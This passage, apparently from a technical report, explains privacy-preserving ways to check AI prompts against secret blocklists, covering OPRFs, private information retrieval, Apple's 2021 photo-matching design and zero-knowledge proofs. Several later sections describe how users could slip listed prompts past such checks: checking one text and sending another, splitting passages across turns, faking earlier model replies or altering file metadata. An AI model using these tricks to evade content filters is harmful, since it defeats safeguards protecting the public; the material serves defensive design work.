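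A cheating user can also send encrypted powers that don't belong to the same number, and so learn more about the list than the protocol should allow. In a 2018 follow-up, Chen, Huang, Laine and Rindal dealt with this by putting every item through an OPRF first. A cheating user can then extract only keyed hashes, which are of little use without the key. Microsoft uses the same combination of OPRF and homomorphic encryption in the Edge browser's Password Monitor.

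### Fetching an entry without revealing which one

In a membership test based on private information retrieval (PIR), the list holder sorts its hashes into numbered rows using a public rule. The user works out which row would contain the item's hash, downloads that row without revealing which one it is, and checks whether the hash is there.

The simplest method uses two servers with identical copies of the list. Suppose the list has four rows, containing 101, 011, 110 and 001 in binary, and the user wants row 3. The user picks a random set of rows, for example 1 and 4, and asks server A to combine them. The server goes digit by digit, writing 1 where an odd number of the rows have a 1 and 0 elsewhere, so rows 1 and 4 give 100. The user then sends server B the same set with row 3 added, and server B returns 010. Combining the two answers in the same way cancels rows 1 and 4 and leaves 110,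 the content of row 3.

Each server receives a set of rows that looks random, so neither can identify the row the user wanted. If the servers share their sets, however, they can identify it as row 3, the only row in which the sets differ.

This method needs very little cryptography, but each server has to read about half the list for every lookup. *Private Blocklist Lookups with Checklist* (Kogan and Corrigan-Gibbs, 2021) describes a system called Checklist that moves most of this work to a preparation stage. Before making any lookups, the user's software picks many random sets of rows. Each set has about √n rows for a list of n rows, or about 1,000 for a list of a million. One server combines the rows in each set and sends back the results, which the user stores.

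When the user later wants a row, the user's software finds a stored set that contains it, removes that row, and sends the rest of the set to the second server. That server combines only the 999 remaining rows. The software then combines the server's answer with the stored result to recover the missing row. In the four-row example, the software might have stored the combination of rows 1 and 3, which is 011. To fetch row 3, it asks the second server for row 1 alone, receives 101, and combines it with 011 to get 110.

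If the software always removed the row it was looking up, the second server could rule out every row in the set it received, so the software occasionally removes a different row instead. It also replaces each set after use, because using the same set twice could reveal what the user was looking for.

According to the documentation for *Checklist*'s code, the work for each lookup in a list of n rows grows with √n, compared with n in the two older two-server schemes the code includes. Ignoring constant factors, a lookup in a million rows takes 1,000 steps instead of a million. The preparation takes about 128 million steps for each user, so the scheme saves work only for users who make many lookups. To update the list without repeating all the preparation, the documentation describes dividing it into sections of increasing size and putting new entries in the smallest, so that most changes affect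 only a small part of what the user has stored.

Kogan and Corrigan-Gibbs modified Firefox to run Safe Browsing checks through Checklist. Their version needed 3.3 times as much communication and 9.8 times as much server computation as ordinary Safe Browsing. It cut total server costs by a factor of 6.7 compared with the best earlier two-server scheme. This is far less than the thousandfold saving per lookup because the total includes the preparation.

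The two servers are the main weakness. Thomas and colleagues call the assumption that they won't collude unproven for encrypted messaging, and if it fails, the user's query has no protection. A secret blocklist adds a further difficulty because both servers need a copy. If the AI provider ran one, it would have the list. The list holder would need to find a second organisation that it trusted with the list and that users trusted not to collude with it.

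Ordinary PIR also doesn't hide the list from the user, who receives the contents of the requested row. This is acceptable for a list of phishing sites, which is why Educated Guesswork considers PIR sufficient for Safe Browsing. The holder of a secret list could fill the rows with keyed hashes from an OPRF, but the user would then have to run both protocols for each check.

Other PIR schemes use encryption to work with only one server. The user sends one encrypted number for each column of the list, a 1 for the column that contains the wanted entry and a 0 for every other column. The server multiplies each column by its encrypted number and adds up the results. The unwanted columns become zero, so the user decrypts the sum to get the wanted column. Without preparation tailored to each user, the server has to process the entire list for every query, because it could skip an entry only if it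 knew the user didn't want it.

*One Server for the Price of Two* (Henzinger, Hong and colleagues, 2023) presents SimplePIR, which processes the database at about 10 gigabytes per second on a single processor core, nearly as fast as the machine can read its memory. For a one-gigabyte database, the user first downloads a 121-megabyte "hint" and then exchanges 242 kilobytes with the server for each lookup. Some newer schemes need no hint, which helps when the list changes often.

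Apple has used single-server PIR since 2024 in Live Caller ID Lookup, which lets an iPhone query an outside service about an incoming number without revealing the number. Homomorphic encryption protects these queries.

### The cost of a billion checks a day

The table compares the methods for a list of a million entries. The SimplePIR figures are estimates scaled down from the one-gigabyte benchmark to a 32-megabyte list, assuming that computation grows with the size of the list and communication with its square root. The homomorphic encryption figures are for batches of 5,000 short items and a list 16 times as long.

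| Method | Communication per check | Server work per check | When the list changes | What protects the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full download of hashes | None, after a 16 MB download | None | Users download the changes | It never leaves the user |
| OPRF | 64 bytes, after a 98 MB download | One operation on an elliptic curve | Users download the changes | Random blinding |
| Homomorphic encryption | About 2.5 KB | About 7 milliseconds | List holder recomputes the affected bins | Encryption |
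| Two-server PIR (Checklist) | 3.3 times ordinary Safe Browsing | 9.8 times ordinary Safe Browsing | Users refresh part of their stored results | At least one honest server |
| Single-server PIR (SimplePIR) | About 43 KB, after a 22 MB hint | About 3 milliseconds | Users download changes to the hint | Encryption |

The OPRF communication figures come from the faster of the two designs by Thomas and colleagues, which requires a larger download than a plain list of hashes would.

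A billion prompts a day is about 11,600 per second. If each OPRF request takes a processor core a tenth of a millisecond, a cautious assumption for current hardware, the list holder would use about 28 core-hours a day. Two cores could handle the average load, but busy periods would require more. The messages would total 64 gigabytes a day.

SimplePIR would keep about 37 cores busy and transfer about 43 terabytes a day. Homomorphic encryption, at the speed Chen, Laine and Rindal measured, would need about 83 of their test machines and 2.5 terabytes of traffic. Kogan and Corrigan-Gibbs' ratios for Checklist can't be converted into core-hours without knowing how much processor time an ordinary Safe Browsing lookup takes.

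These protocols would cost little compared with answering the prompts. At an assumed five cents per core-hour and five cents per gigabyte of outgoing data, the OPRF would cost about $3 a day and SimplePIR about $1,100, nearly all of it for data transfer. If answering a prompt costs even a tenth of a cent, answering a billion prompts costs $1 million.

The user would hardly notice the delay from the check. Firefox starts loading a page while it waits for the Safe Browsing result, and waits only to display it. An AI provider could likewise start generating an answer during the check and withhold it until the result arrived.

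Finding a listed passage inside a longer prompt would take more computing power and network traffic. The passage could start at any word, so the software might run 500 checks on a 500-word prompt instead of one. The OPRF would then need nearly 600 cores, which a large provider could afford. SimplePIR would need about 18,500 cores and more than 21 petabytes of traffic a day.

Whether downloading the list is practical also depends on who makes the queries. A few AI providers can easily download a 98-megabyte list. If 100 million users each needed a copy on their own device, the list holder would have to send almost 10 petabytes, and repeat much of this after changing its key.

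### What a quantum computer would break

The OPRF is the most exposed of these methods to quantum attacks. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) notes that quantum computers will probably one day threaten RSA and ECDSA, two widely used public-key systems. Like ECDSA, the OPRF key depends on the discrete logarithm problem for elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could solve with Shor's 1994 algorithm.

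This would expose the list more than the prompts. Someone who recovered k could compute keyed hashes for any number of guesses and compare them with the published list, without sending any queries. The blinded messages would stay safe, even if an attacker had recorded them years earlier. In the small example, 12 fits every possible hash equally well, so even a quantum computer couldn't determine which hash was used. Designs in which the user sends the finished keyed hash to a database, as SecureDNA's customers do, are more vulnerable, because an attacker with the key and a recording could test guesses about the item too.

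The security of the simple two-server method does not depend on a hard mathematical problem, so a quantum computer does not help an attacker break it. Checklist adds pseudorandom sets generated with standard symmetric cryptography, which known quantum attacks weaken only moderately. But an eavesdropper who records the traffic to both servers and later breaks the encryption of the network connections can combine the two queries and recover the item. The connections therefore need quantum-resistant encryption. Most web browsers and servers now support it in the form of ML-KEM, a US standard, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026).

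Homomorphic encryption usually relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its security depends on the difficulty of learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving a large system of equations that includes small random errors. Most efficient schemes use Ring-LWE, a structured version that replaces large tables of numbers with polynomials. Researchers have long expected both versions to withstand quantum computers, but on November 30, 2026, Anthropic published an algorithm that weakens this expectation for some structured lattices.

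The algorithm needs a quantum computer and runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem size but much more slowly than an exponential. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by cryptographers to whom Anthropic had shown the results in advance, gives the running time for lattices of rank k (roughly the number of polynomials side by side) and degree n (the size of each polynomial). Ignoring smaller factors, the time is n raised to the power of log n times a polynomial in k. For any fixed rank, this becomes n^O(log n).

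CIRG's assessment focuses on the US standards and does not discuss homomorphic encryption, but its analysis suggests that the result is more relevant there. The new algorithm's advantage over earlier attacks grows with the degree. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an update in which Aaronson stresses that the computation the algorithm requires rises exponentially with a polynomial in the rank. ML-KEM keeps the degree at 256 and gains security by increasing the rank. Homomorphic schemes based on Ring-LWE have the lowest possible rank and typically use degrees between 4,096 and 32,768. Their designers raise the degree to allow longer computations, which also increases the algorithm's advantage.

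This does not mean that anyone could break these schemes, even with a large quantum computer. For a degree of 8,192, or 2¹³, an attack taking exactly n^(log₂ n) steps would need 2¹⁶⁹, well above the 2¹²⁸ that designers usually aim for. That figure is only an illustration, because the formula omits constants that could make the true number much higher, and later improvements could lower it. CIRG found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the US standards. Ryan, of the security company Trail of Bits, adds that the size of the errors and of the modulus strongly affects whether an attack succeeds. Homomorphic schemes use much larger moduli than ML-KEM, so they would need a separate estimate.

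CIRG expects the attack to improve soon. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and are slightly faster than exponential. One possible response is to build homomorphic encryption on lattices of higher rank. In *Homomorphic Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a master's thesis written before Anthropic's result, Stehling (2024) studied how to convert Ring-LWE schemes so that they keep a fixed degree and gain security from the rank, as ML-KEM does.

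SimplePIR's security is better supported because it relies on plain LWE, without the extra structure. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for them. When NIST, the US standards agency, chose structured lattices in 2022, Aaronson asked why it did not accept larger keys in exchange for a problem less likely to have a clever solution. Designers of private lookups face the same choice, since plain LWE makes SimplePIR's hint and messages large.

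An attacker who broke the encryption in a membership test would learn only a hash of the prompt and would still have to guess the prompt itself. But encrypted queries recorded today could become readable later, which is not possible with blinded OPRF messages. The OPRF is therefore safer if hiding prompts for decades matters more than hiding the list, even though a quantum computer would break its key first.

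## Telling the provider only about matches: Apple's 2021 design

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to find known child abuse images among the photos that US customers uploaded to iCloud Photos, its online storage service, while learning nothing about their other photos. The plan used private set intersection (PSI), a family of protocols for finding the items that two private sets have in common. A private membership test is the case where one set has a single item. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes the protocol and proves its security. Apple never launched the system, but it remains the most fully specified design for telling a company about matches and nothing else.

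At the time, Apple could read iCloud photos and could have compared them with a list on its own servers. Educated Guesswork's *Overview of Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* found the extra cryptography puzzling for this reason. It suggested that Apple might have planned to encrypt iCloud photos so that it could no longer read them, and wanted a check that would still work. An AI provider that could not read its users' prompts would need the same kind of check.

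### A table for every phone and a voucher for every photo

The protocol allows only two kinds of message. Apple sends every phone the same table of scrambled hashes as part of a software update. The phone sends Apple a sealed record, called a voucher, with each photo it uploads, and Apple's server never replies to these vouchers.

The scrambling works like the blinded hashes in the previous section, and this example uses the same small numbers. All arithmetic is modulo 23, the server's secret key is k = 5, and the listed hashes 3 and 2 appear in the table as 3⁵ = 13 and 2⁵ = 9. The server also publishes a reference pair, 8 and 8⁵ = 16.

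1. The phone computes the photo's hash, which is 3. A public rule tells it which row of the table to look in, and it finds 13 there.
2. It picks two random exponents, 6 and 3. From its own hash and the first reference number it computes Q = 3⁶ × 8³ = 4.
3. It does the same with the table entry and the second reference number, which gives S = 13⁶ × 16³ = 12.
4. It seals the voucher with an encryption key made from S, and sends the voucher and Q to Apple, but not S.
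5. The server raises Q to its secret key and gets 4⁵ = 12. This equals S, so the server can open the voucher.

The last step works because 13 and 16 are the fifth powers of 3 and 8, which makes S the fifth power of Q. If the photo's hash were 18 and its row also contained 13, Q would be 18⁶ × 8³ = 2. The server would compute 2⁵ = 9, but S would still be 12, so the voucher would stay sealed.

The phone can't tell these cases apart. It would need the server's key to find out whether 13 is the scrambled form of its own hash. It also can't learn anything from an empty row, because the server fills empty rows with random values. The phone therefore learns only the size of the list, and its user can't probe the list with test images as long as Apple does nothing the user can notice.

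The real protocol uses an elliptic curve and gives each hash two possible rows, so that more of the list fits into the table. The phone seals the voucher's key once for each row and shuffles the two copies, and the server can open at most one. Apple would drop the few hashes that fit in neither row, and so would miss some matches.

The proofs suggest that a quantum computer would not let Apple open every voucher, although Educated Guesswork suspected it might. For a photo that isn't on the list, S is random and independent of Q, so no amount of computing could derive one from the other. Apple could then attack only the voucher's symmetric encryption. As with the OPRF, a quantum computer would therefore threaten the list more than the user's items.

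### How 30 matches stay sealed

Opening a voucher in this way removes only its outer layer. The voucher still holds a small copy of the photo, encrypted with a second key. The phone uses the same second key for all the photos in the account and never sends the key itself to Apple, but it includes one share of the key in each voucher. This technique, called threshold secret sharing, splits a secret so that a set number of shares reveals it and any smaller number reveals nothing.

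A straight line can be used to split a key so that any two shares recover it. Suppose the key is 7. The phone picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. Each share is a point on the line, such as (1, 10) or (4, 19). Someone who has only (1, 10) can draw a line from it to any height on the axis, so the key could be any number. Someone who also has (4, 19) can draw only one line through both points. Its slope is (19 − 10) / (4 − 1) = 3, so it crosses the axis at 10 − 3 = 7. Real systems use a finite set of numbers instead of the ordinary ones, which makes every key equally likely to someone with too few shares.

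Three points determine a parabola, and 31 determine a curve of degree 30. In its threat model review, Apple (2021) said it planned to start with a threshold of 30 matches, which an account would have to exceed. The 31st match would therefore give the server the key to the small copies of all the matching photos, including any that the user uploaded later. Photos that didn't match would stay encrypted.

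Each device derives each share from the photo's identifier, so if a user's phone and tablet upload the same photo, they produce the same share, and it counts once.

Secret sharing hides the photos while the number of matches is below the threshold, but the server could still count the vouchers whose outer layer it had opened. To obscure this count, the phone replaces some vouchers with dummies. A dummy's outer layer always opens, but the dummy contains a random point instead of a real share.

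Once an account exceeds the threshold, the server has to separate the real shares from the random points. With 31 real matches and 30 dummies, there are about 2 × 10¹⁷ possible sets of 31 to try. Bhowmick and colleagues avoid this search by putting extra numbers in each voucher. The numbers in real vouchers follow a pattern, which the server can find by solving a system of linear equations, but only once it has at least 31 real vouchers.

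Apple stated that its servers could not count the true matches below the threshold. They could not get an exact count, but Educated Guesswork pointed out that Apple could estimate the number if it knew how often phones send dummies. Suppose phones send dummies at random, averaging 30 per account. If 32 vouchers open, Apple learns very little. If 55 open, it has good reason to suspect true matches, because an account with none would produce 55 or more less than once in 30,000 times. How well the dummies hide the count therefore depends on how the phone chooses them, and Lewis complained in *Revisiting First Impressions* that Apple had revealed very little about this.

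### The arithmetic of false matches

Apple's hash, NeuralHash, gives the same result for slightly cropped or resized copies of an image. It also occasionally gives two unrelated photos the same hash. Suppose this produces one false match per million photos, and each account has 10,000 photos. An account will then have 0.01 false matches on average. If false matches are independent, the chance of at least m in an account is approximately 0.01ᵐ/m!, which is 1% for one match and 1 in 20,000 for two.

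| Matches needed | Accounts that reach this by chance | Number in a billion accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 2 | 1 in 20,000 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 6 million | 170 |
| 4 | 1 in 2.4 billion | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1 in 1.2 trillion | 0.0008 |

Apple claimed that it would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion. *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) gives this as a yearly rate, while the threat model review gives it per account, with no time period. For a library of 10,000 photos, requiring five matches would be enough to meet this rate. Apple set the threshold at 30 matches because it assumed that every library was larger than the largest one it stored. Based on Apple's numbers, that threshold would keep the error rate at one in a trillion for a library of about six million photos.

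Apple also assumed a cautious error rate of one false match per million photos. When it compared 100 million harmless photos with hashes from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of such material, it found three false matches. Apple described its assumed rate as two orders of magnitude more conservative than this result, but the actual factor is about 33.

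Lewis objected that 100 million photos was not a large sample, and that nobody outside Apple knew what they showed. The sample size is the smaller problem, because three errors in 100 million would be very unlikely if the true rate for such photos were anywhere near one in a million. But the error rate for one mixture of photos may be a poor guide to the rate for a library with a very different mixture.

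### When false matches come together

The calculation also assumes that one false match in a library doesn't make another more likely. Copies of the same photo violate this assumption. Bhowmick and colleagues acknowledge that two copies with different identifiers count twice towards the threshold, and leave the problem to an unspecified mechanism outside the protocol.

Suppose someone has 31 nearly identical photos of a sunset, all with the same hash. If that hash happens to be on the list, all 31 match. At Apple's assumed error rate, the chance of this is one in a million, compared with about 10⁻⁹⁶ for 31 independent false matches in a library of 10,000 photos. If one account in 100 had such a set, a service with a billion accounts would wrongly unlock about ten accounts. That number is small, and a human reviewer would see only sunsets, but it is 10,000 times the rate Apple claimed.

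How often NeuralHash gives different photos the same hash also depends on what the photos show. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, ran it on 202,599 photos without people and found no two different images with the same hash. They found 12 such collisions among the same number of celebrity portraits. They estimate that about 0.06% of the images in a set of a million portraits would share a hash with a different image, and they report that Apple reproduced all their results.

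If Apple's list contained a million similar faces, a user with 30,000 portraits could expect about 18 false matches, and one such user in several hundred would exceed the threshold. This estimate is probably far too pessimistic, because if even a tenth of Apple's test photos had produced false matches at this rate, Apple would have found about 6,000 instead of three. A threshold of 30 protects users even if the error rate is well above the one Apple measured, but it protects them much less if false matches come in groups.

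Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* adds that the calculation fails if someone is trying to cause matches. Researchers have altered images to avoid matches and to force them. Apple planned to run a second, independent hash on the unlocked copies before a person looked at them. This second check would stop most forced matches if attackers could not also obtain that hash.

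A high threshold also lets some offenders through. In *Apple's CSAM detection technology*, an outside assessment that Apple published, Forsyth (2021) described the rate of missed matches as moderate and thought the system would almost certainly catch anyone who stored many known images. But someone with 30 known images would never exceed the threshold, and if the hash missed half of all listed images, a user would need about 60 before detection became likely. Apple accepted this and described the goal as finding "collections" of known images.

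### From announcement to abandonment

Criticism began soon after the announcement. Fortune (2021) reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, feared "broader abuses" if the system were used to look for other kinds of content. According to MacRumors' *University Researchers Who Built a CSAM Scanning System* (2021), academics who had built a working prototype with the same aim urged Apple not to use the technology.

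Lewis wrote that Apple could have answered many of her technical objections by publishing all its documents on the first day, along with an error rate that others could verify. But neither disclosure nor better engineering would have changed her moral objection to treating every customer as a potential criminal.

Apple postponed the launch in September 2021 and cancelled it in December 2022, on the same day it announced new security features for iCloud. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, Apple said that children could be protected "without companies combing through personal data". Instead, it chose to expand Communication Safety, which warns children about nude images and does all its processing on the device.

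Apple gave fuller reasons in August 2023, after a child safety group called the Heat Initiative asked it to revive the plan. In its reply, Apple (2023) concluded that it could not build the system without endangering its users' security and privacy. It said scanning would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit and could lead to demands to search for other kinds of content. Apple also mentioned parents on other platforms who had come under suspicion for innocent pictures of their babies.

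The last argument applies better to classifiers than to Apple's own design, because a new photo of a baby is not on any list of known images. Apple's main objections were to scanning private data at all, and they would apply equally to a system with no false matches. Apple did not claim that the cryptography had failed.

### Thresholds for prompts

An AI provider could in principle use the same protocol, with a voucher for each prompt instead of each photo, but it would need to react much faster. Apple did not need quick results, and Bhowmick and colleagues suggest processing the vouchers about once a week. By then an AI model would have answered the prompt, so the provider could still close the account but could no longer withhold the answer.

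The threshold is a bigger difficulty. Thirty matches may be a reasonable standard for an account that keeps sending known scam scripts or spam templates, where the pattern matters and one more message does little harm. A thirty-match threshold makes no sense for a listed request for help with a biological weapon, since the first answer could do the damage. A provider could put such items on a separate list with no threshold. Bhowmick and colleagues describe a simpler version of their protocol that has no threshold and reveals the contents of each matching voucher immediately.

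Without a threshold, every false match exposes someone's prompt. But chance matches are negligibly rare with long cryptographic hashes, so the provider would not need a threshold to guard against them.

Most of the remaining mistakes would involve people who had a good reason to send a listed text, such as a security researcher who asks a model to explain a known jailbreak. A threshold might protect someone who does this once, but not a researcher who tests hundreds of jailbreaks, because those matches all come from the same work and so aren't independent.

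The provider would also have to decide what counts as one account. A company whose software sends a million prompts a day would get one false match a day at Apple's assumed error rate and exceed the threshold within about a month. The provider could count only recent matches or raise the threshold for large customers, but a higher threshold would also let a criminal inside such a company send more listed prompts undetected. Someone with ten small accounts could send 300 listed prompts without exceeding the threshold on any of them.

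## Making sure the text checked is the text the model answers

A user can get a listed prompt past a private membership test without breaking any cryptography, by running the test on "What is the capital of France?" and then sending the listed prompt to the model. In the small blinding example, a user whose prompt has the listed hash 3 could blind the unlisted number 4 instead, and the test would find no match.

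Protocols that are secure against cheating do not stop a user from submitting a false item, because they are only designed to be as secure as the trusted notary, who would accept the false item too. The zero-knowledge proof in the verifiable version of the protocol doesn't prevent this either, because it is about the list holder's key, not where the user's input came from.

Users can have one text checked and send the model another only if their own software runs the check and the provider can't read the prompt. They can't do this when an AI company checks prompts on its own servers against an outside laboratory's list, although a dishonest company could skip the check. If the model runs on encrypted data or inside protected hardware, the system needs a way to ensure that the model receives the same text that was checked.

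### One ciphertext or one program

If the model runs under homomorphic encryption, the user can encrypt the prompt once, and the provider can use the same ciphertext for the check and the model. The provider can also make the answer depend on the check. In the earlier example, with the list 2, 5 and 7 and arithmetic modulo 17, the list polynomial gave 6 for the unlisted number 4 and 0 for the listed number 5. Any nonzero number raised to the 16th power modulo 17 gives 1, while 0 stays 0. If the provider raises the encrypted polynomial value to the 16th power and multiplies the encrypted answer by the result, the user decrypts the real answer for 4 and only zeros for 5.

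This works only if the number being checked comes from the encrypted prompt itself. A user who supplies the hash separately can supply the wrong one, so the provider has to compute the hash under encryption too. This takes a lot of computation because cryptographic hashes scramble individual bits over many rounds. Encrypted models also often use approximate arithmetic, which can't produce the exact bits that a hash needs. The user might also have to prove that the ciphertext is well formed, since a malformed one could make the two computations behave differently. These steps add to the computation needed to run the model on encrypted data, which is already the main obstacle.

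Protected hardware makes it much easier to ensure that the model answers the same text that was checked. The user's software requests attestation, the hardware's signed statement of which code is running, and encrypts the prompt so that only that code can decrypt it. The code then looks up the prompt in the blocklist and passes the same text to the model, with almost no overhead.

Both sides have to trust a good deal of technology for this, which in the design by Li and colleagues includes the processors, the graphics chips, the Linux kernel and Nvidia's software. Their system handles each prompt in a separate user process that the provider does not trust, so the check would have to run in a part that both sides trust, such as the controller that already inspects everything these processes send out.

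### Proving that a hidden prompt is not on the list

The user can also commit to a prompt and prove something about it without showing it. To commit, the user's software hashes the prompt together with a long random string and sends the hash. The random string prevents anyone from guessing the prompt from the hash, and the user can't find a different prompt with the same hash.

Sorting a list makes it easy to prove that an item is not on it, even when the list has millions of entries. Suppose the list holder's sorted hashes are 2, 5, 7 and 9. To prove that 4 is missing, the user only has to show that 2 and 5 are neighbours on the list, since 4 would have to come between them.

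To prevent the user from inventing neighbours, the list holder builds a Merkle tree. The holder hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one hash, the root, remains. Anyone who knows the root can confirm that an entry belongs to the list by recomputing one path through the tree, which takes 21 steps for two million entries. The user does this inside a zero-knowledge proof, so the verifier sees neither the item nor its neighbours.

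The proof must also show that the committed prompt is the text the model receives. *Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (Grubbs, Arun and colleagues, 2022) solves a closely related problem for web traffic. A middlebox is a machine that filters a network's traffic, for example to block adult sites at a school. Middleboxes used to read the requests browsers send to look up a site's address, but many browsers now encrypt these requests. In the paper's design, the browser sends each encrypted request with a proof that the site is not on the blocklist. The middlebox forwards the request only if the proof is valid, and learns nothing else about the request.

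The proof covers three steps:

1. The encrypted request decrypts to a certain text.
2. That text asks for a certain site.
3. That site is not on the list.

The first step is difficult because TLS encryption does not bind the sender to one text. Someone can construct a single ciphertext that decrypts to a harmless request with one key and a forbidden request with another. A browser could then use the harmless request in its proof while the server reads the forbidden one.

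Grubbs and colleagues noticed that the messages the browser and server exchange to open a connection determine which key the server will use, so the browser has to prove that it used this key. Rerunning the whole key exchange inside the proof took 94 seconds. A shortcut that rechecks only the last part of a hash sent by the server cut this to 16.5 seconds, and the browser needs to do it only once per connection.

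They tested the design with a public list of two million adult sites. They also outlined, but did not implement, a version for secret lists that combines the proof with an OPRF. The browser blinds the site's name, gets back its keyed hash, and proves that this hash is not on the published list of keyed hashes. It also proves that the blinded name is the one in the encrypted request, which an ordinary membership test does not prove.

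The nearest equivalent for AI services may be an employer that wants to stop staff from pasting certain confidential files into an outside chatbot without reading their other prompts. The chatbot's provider would still decrypt every prompt. If the model ran in protected hardware, a gateway outside the hardware could verify such proofs, but the program inside could do an ordinary lookup with far less computation.

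### How long the proofs take

In 2024 Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues, in *Zombie*, presented a faster system based on the same idea. The table gives times for both systems.

| System | What the user proves | Text size | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grubbs and colleagues | Site is not on the list (request over TLS) | 255 bytes | 3.1 seconds | Under 5 milliseconds |
| Grubbs and colleagues | Site is not on the list (request over HTTPS) | 500 bytes | 6.8 seconds | Under 5 milliseconds |
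| Zhang and colleagues | Site is not on the list (request over TLS) | 255 bytes | 0.37 seconds | 40 milliseconds |
| Zhang and colleagues | Text contains no US bank, tax or identity numbers | 100 bytes | 0.21 seconds | 29 milliseconds |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same | 2,000 bytes | 6.4 seconds | 320 milliseconds |

Part of the improvement comes from better hardware. Zhang and colleagues estimate that on their 16-core machine, the older system would take 1.2 seconds to do what theirs does in 0.37 seconds.

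The user's software can reduce the delay further by preparing part of the proof in advance. TLS combines each message with a stream of random-looking bytes that doesn't depend on the message, so before the user types anything, the software can prove that it generated this stream correctly. This brings the total delay to about a quarter of a second.

The middlebox can also forward a request immediately and require the proof afterwards, which removes the delay but lets some forbidden requests through. Zhang and colleagues mention a variant that would work better for prompts, in which the middlebox forwards the request but holds back the response until the proof arrives. A model often needs several seconds to write an answer, so a short proof would be ready first.

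Verification also takes little compute. One of their machines verified up to 380 proofs per second for 255-byte messages. At that rate, about 31 machines could verify the proofs for a billion short prompts a day.

The burden falls mainly on the user and grows with the length of the text. In the table, the proof for 2,000 bytes of text, about 350 words, needed 10 gigabytes of memory. At the same speed per byte, a 300,000-byte contract would take 16 minutes. Cutting it into 100-byte pieces would save memory and reduce the time to about 10 minutes, but the system checks each piece separately and would miss a passage that spans two pieces. The rules in this test search for patterns, so an exact lookup might need less computation, but the proof would still have to decrypt every byte, which takes more work than the pattern search.

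Phones can already produce small proofs quickly. *Context-Binding Gaps in Stateful Zero-Knowledge Proximity Proofs* (2026) reports that a proof about the user's location took 194 milliseconds in an iPhone's browser and 280 on an Android phone. It also describes a prototype that accepted a valid proof the user had created for a different purpose, because the proof did not specify its purpose. Adding this information had no measurable effect on proving time. A proof about a prompt should likewise identify the conversation, the turn and the version of the list, or a user could reuse an old proof.

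These methods guard against dishonest users. If an outside body also wants evidence that the provider answered only checked prompts, the provider would have to prove what it fed into the model. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a chain of proofs, one for each layer of a language model, that begins with a hash of the prompt in numerical form and ends with a hash of the answer. If the blocklist proof used the same starting hash, the outside body could confirm that the answer came from the checked prompt. The provider needs the readable prompt to produce these proofs, so this method would not hide the prompt from the provider.

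### Tokens for prompts that pass

The check and the model can also run at different times and in different places if the checker issues a signed token for each prompt that passes. The token has to contain a hash of the prompt, or the user could attach it to a different prompt. It should also be unlinkable, meaning the checker can't recognise it later and work out who sent which prompt.

*(Concurrently Secure) Blind Schnorr Signatures* (Fuchsbauer and Wolf, 2023) describes a suitable signature scheme. The user encrypts the message and the random values that will disguise the signature, then sends them to the signer. After the signer's first reply, the user proves in zero knowledge that the next step uses those same values and that the hidden message meets an agreed condition. The signer then completes the signature without seeing the message. Here the message would be the prompt's hash, and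 the condition would be that the hash isn't on the blocklist.

On a laptop, the proof takes less than two seconds if the cryptography is chosen to suit it, and one to three minutes if the signatures have to work with Bitcoin. A blocklist lookup would add to these times.

Whoever runs the model must compare the token with the prompt, so tokens alone do not hide the prompt from an ordinary provider. They could be useful if the list holder doesn't want to put its list in the provider's protected hardware, because the program there would only have to verify a signature. Tokens could also let a provider read prompts without knowing who sent them.

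*ZK API Usage Credits*, by Crapis and Buterin, proposes a similar scheme for anonymous payment. Users deposit money and attach a numbered ticket to each request. Each ticket has its own straight line, which crosses the vertical axis at the user's secret key, as in the earlier example of splitting a key. The hash of the prompt determines which point on the line the user reveals. With a key of 7 and a slope of 3, a prompt whose hash is 1 reveals the point (1, 10). If the user attaches the same ticket to a prompt whose hash is 4, the provider also gets (4, 19) and can use the two points to calculate the key and take the deposit.

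This ties each ticket to one prompt but does not check the prompt against a list. The provider reads the prompts and can destroy a separate deposit if a prompt breaks the provider's rules. The anonymity is also imperfect. In a reply to the proposal, a former Hugging Face engineer pointed out that response times and answer lengths could reveal which requests came from the same user. The content of the prompts might also reveal this.

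### Conversations, files and tools

A website lookup is a single short request, but a conversation with an AI model builds on earlier turns. With many AI services, the user's software resends the whole conversation with each new message. If the system checks only the new message, a user can hide blocklisted text in an earlier turn, including in a reply falsely attributed to the model.

Checking the whole conversation at every turn prevents this, but if each turn adds 500 words, the system checks 27,500 words over ten turns instead of 5,000. A method that requires less checking is to make each commitment include the previous one, so that the user can't change the history. The user's proof would then have to cover only the new text and the end of the previous turn, in case a listed passage runs across the boundary.

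Even then, a user can send half of a listed passage, wait for the model to reply "OK", and send the other half with a request to join them. The passage never appears in one piece, so an exact check finds nothing. The systems of Grubbs et al. and Zhang et al. don't connect separate messages. The Grubbs implementation can't even handle a single request that TLS splits into several records, and the Zhang system requires rules that apply to each packet separately.

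Files create a different problem, because software usually extracts the text from a PDF and passes only that text to the model. Changing the PDF's metadata changes its hash but not the extracted text, so a check on the file's hash would miss a listed document that the model can still read. The check has to use the extracted text, and a zero-knowledge proof would have to cover the extraction. Zhang and colleagues support plain text files but not PDFs.

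Even simple formats need care. In one test, Grubbs and colleagues had to find the end of a request's first line. They included this search in the proof because a user who could choose the position might point to a later line that looked acceptable.

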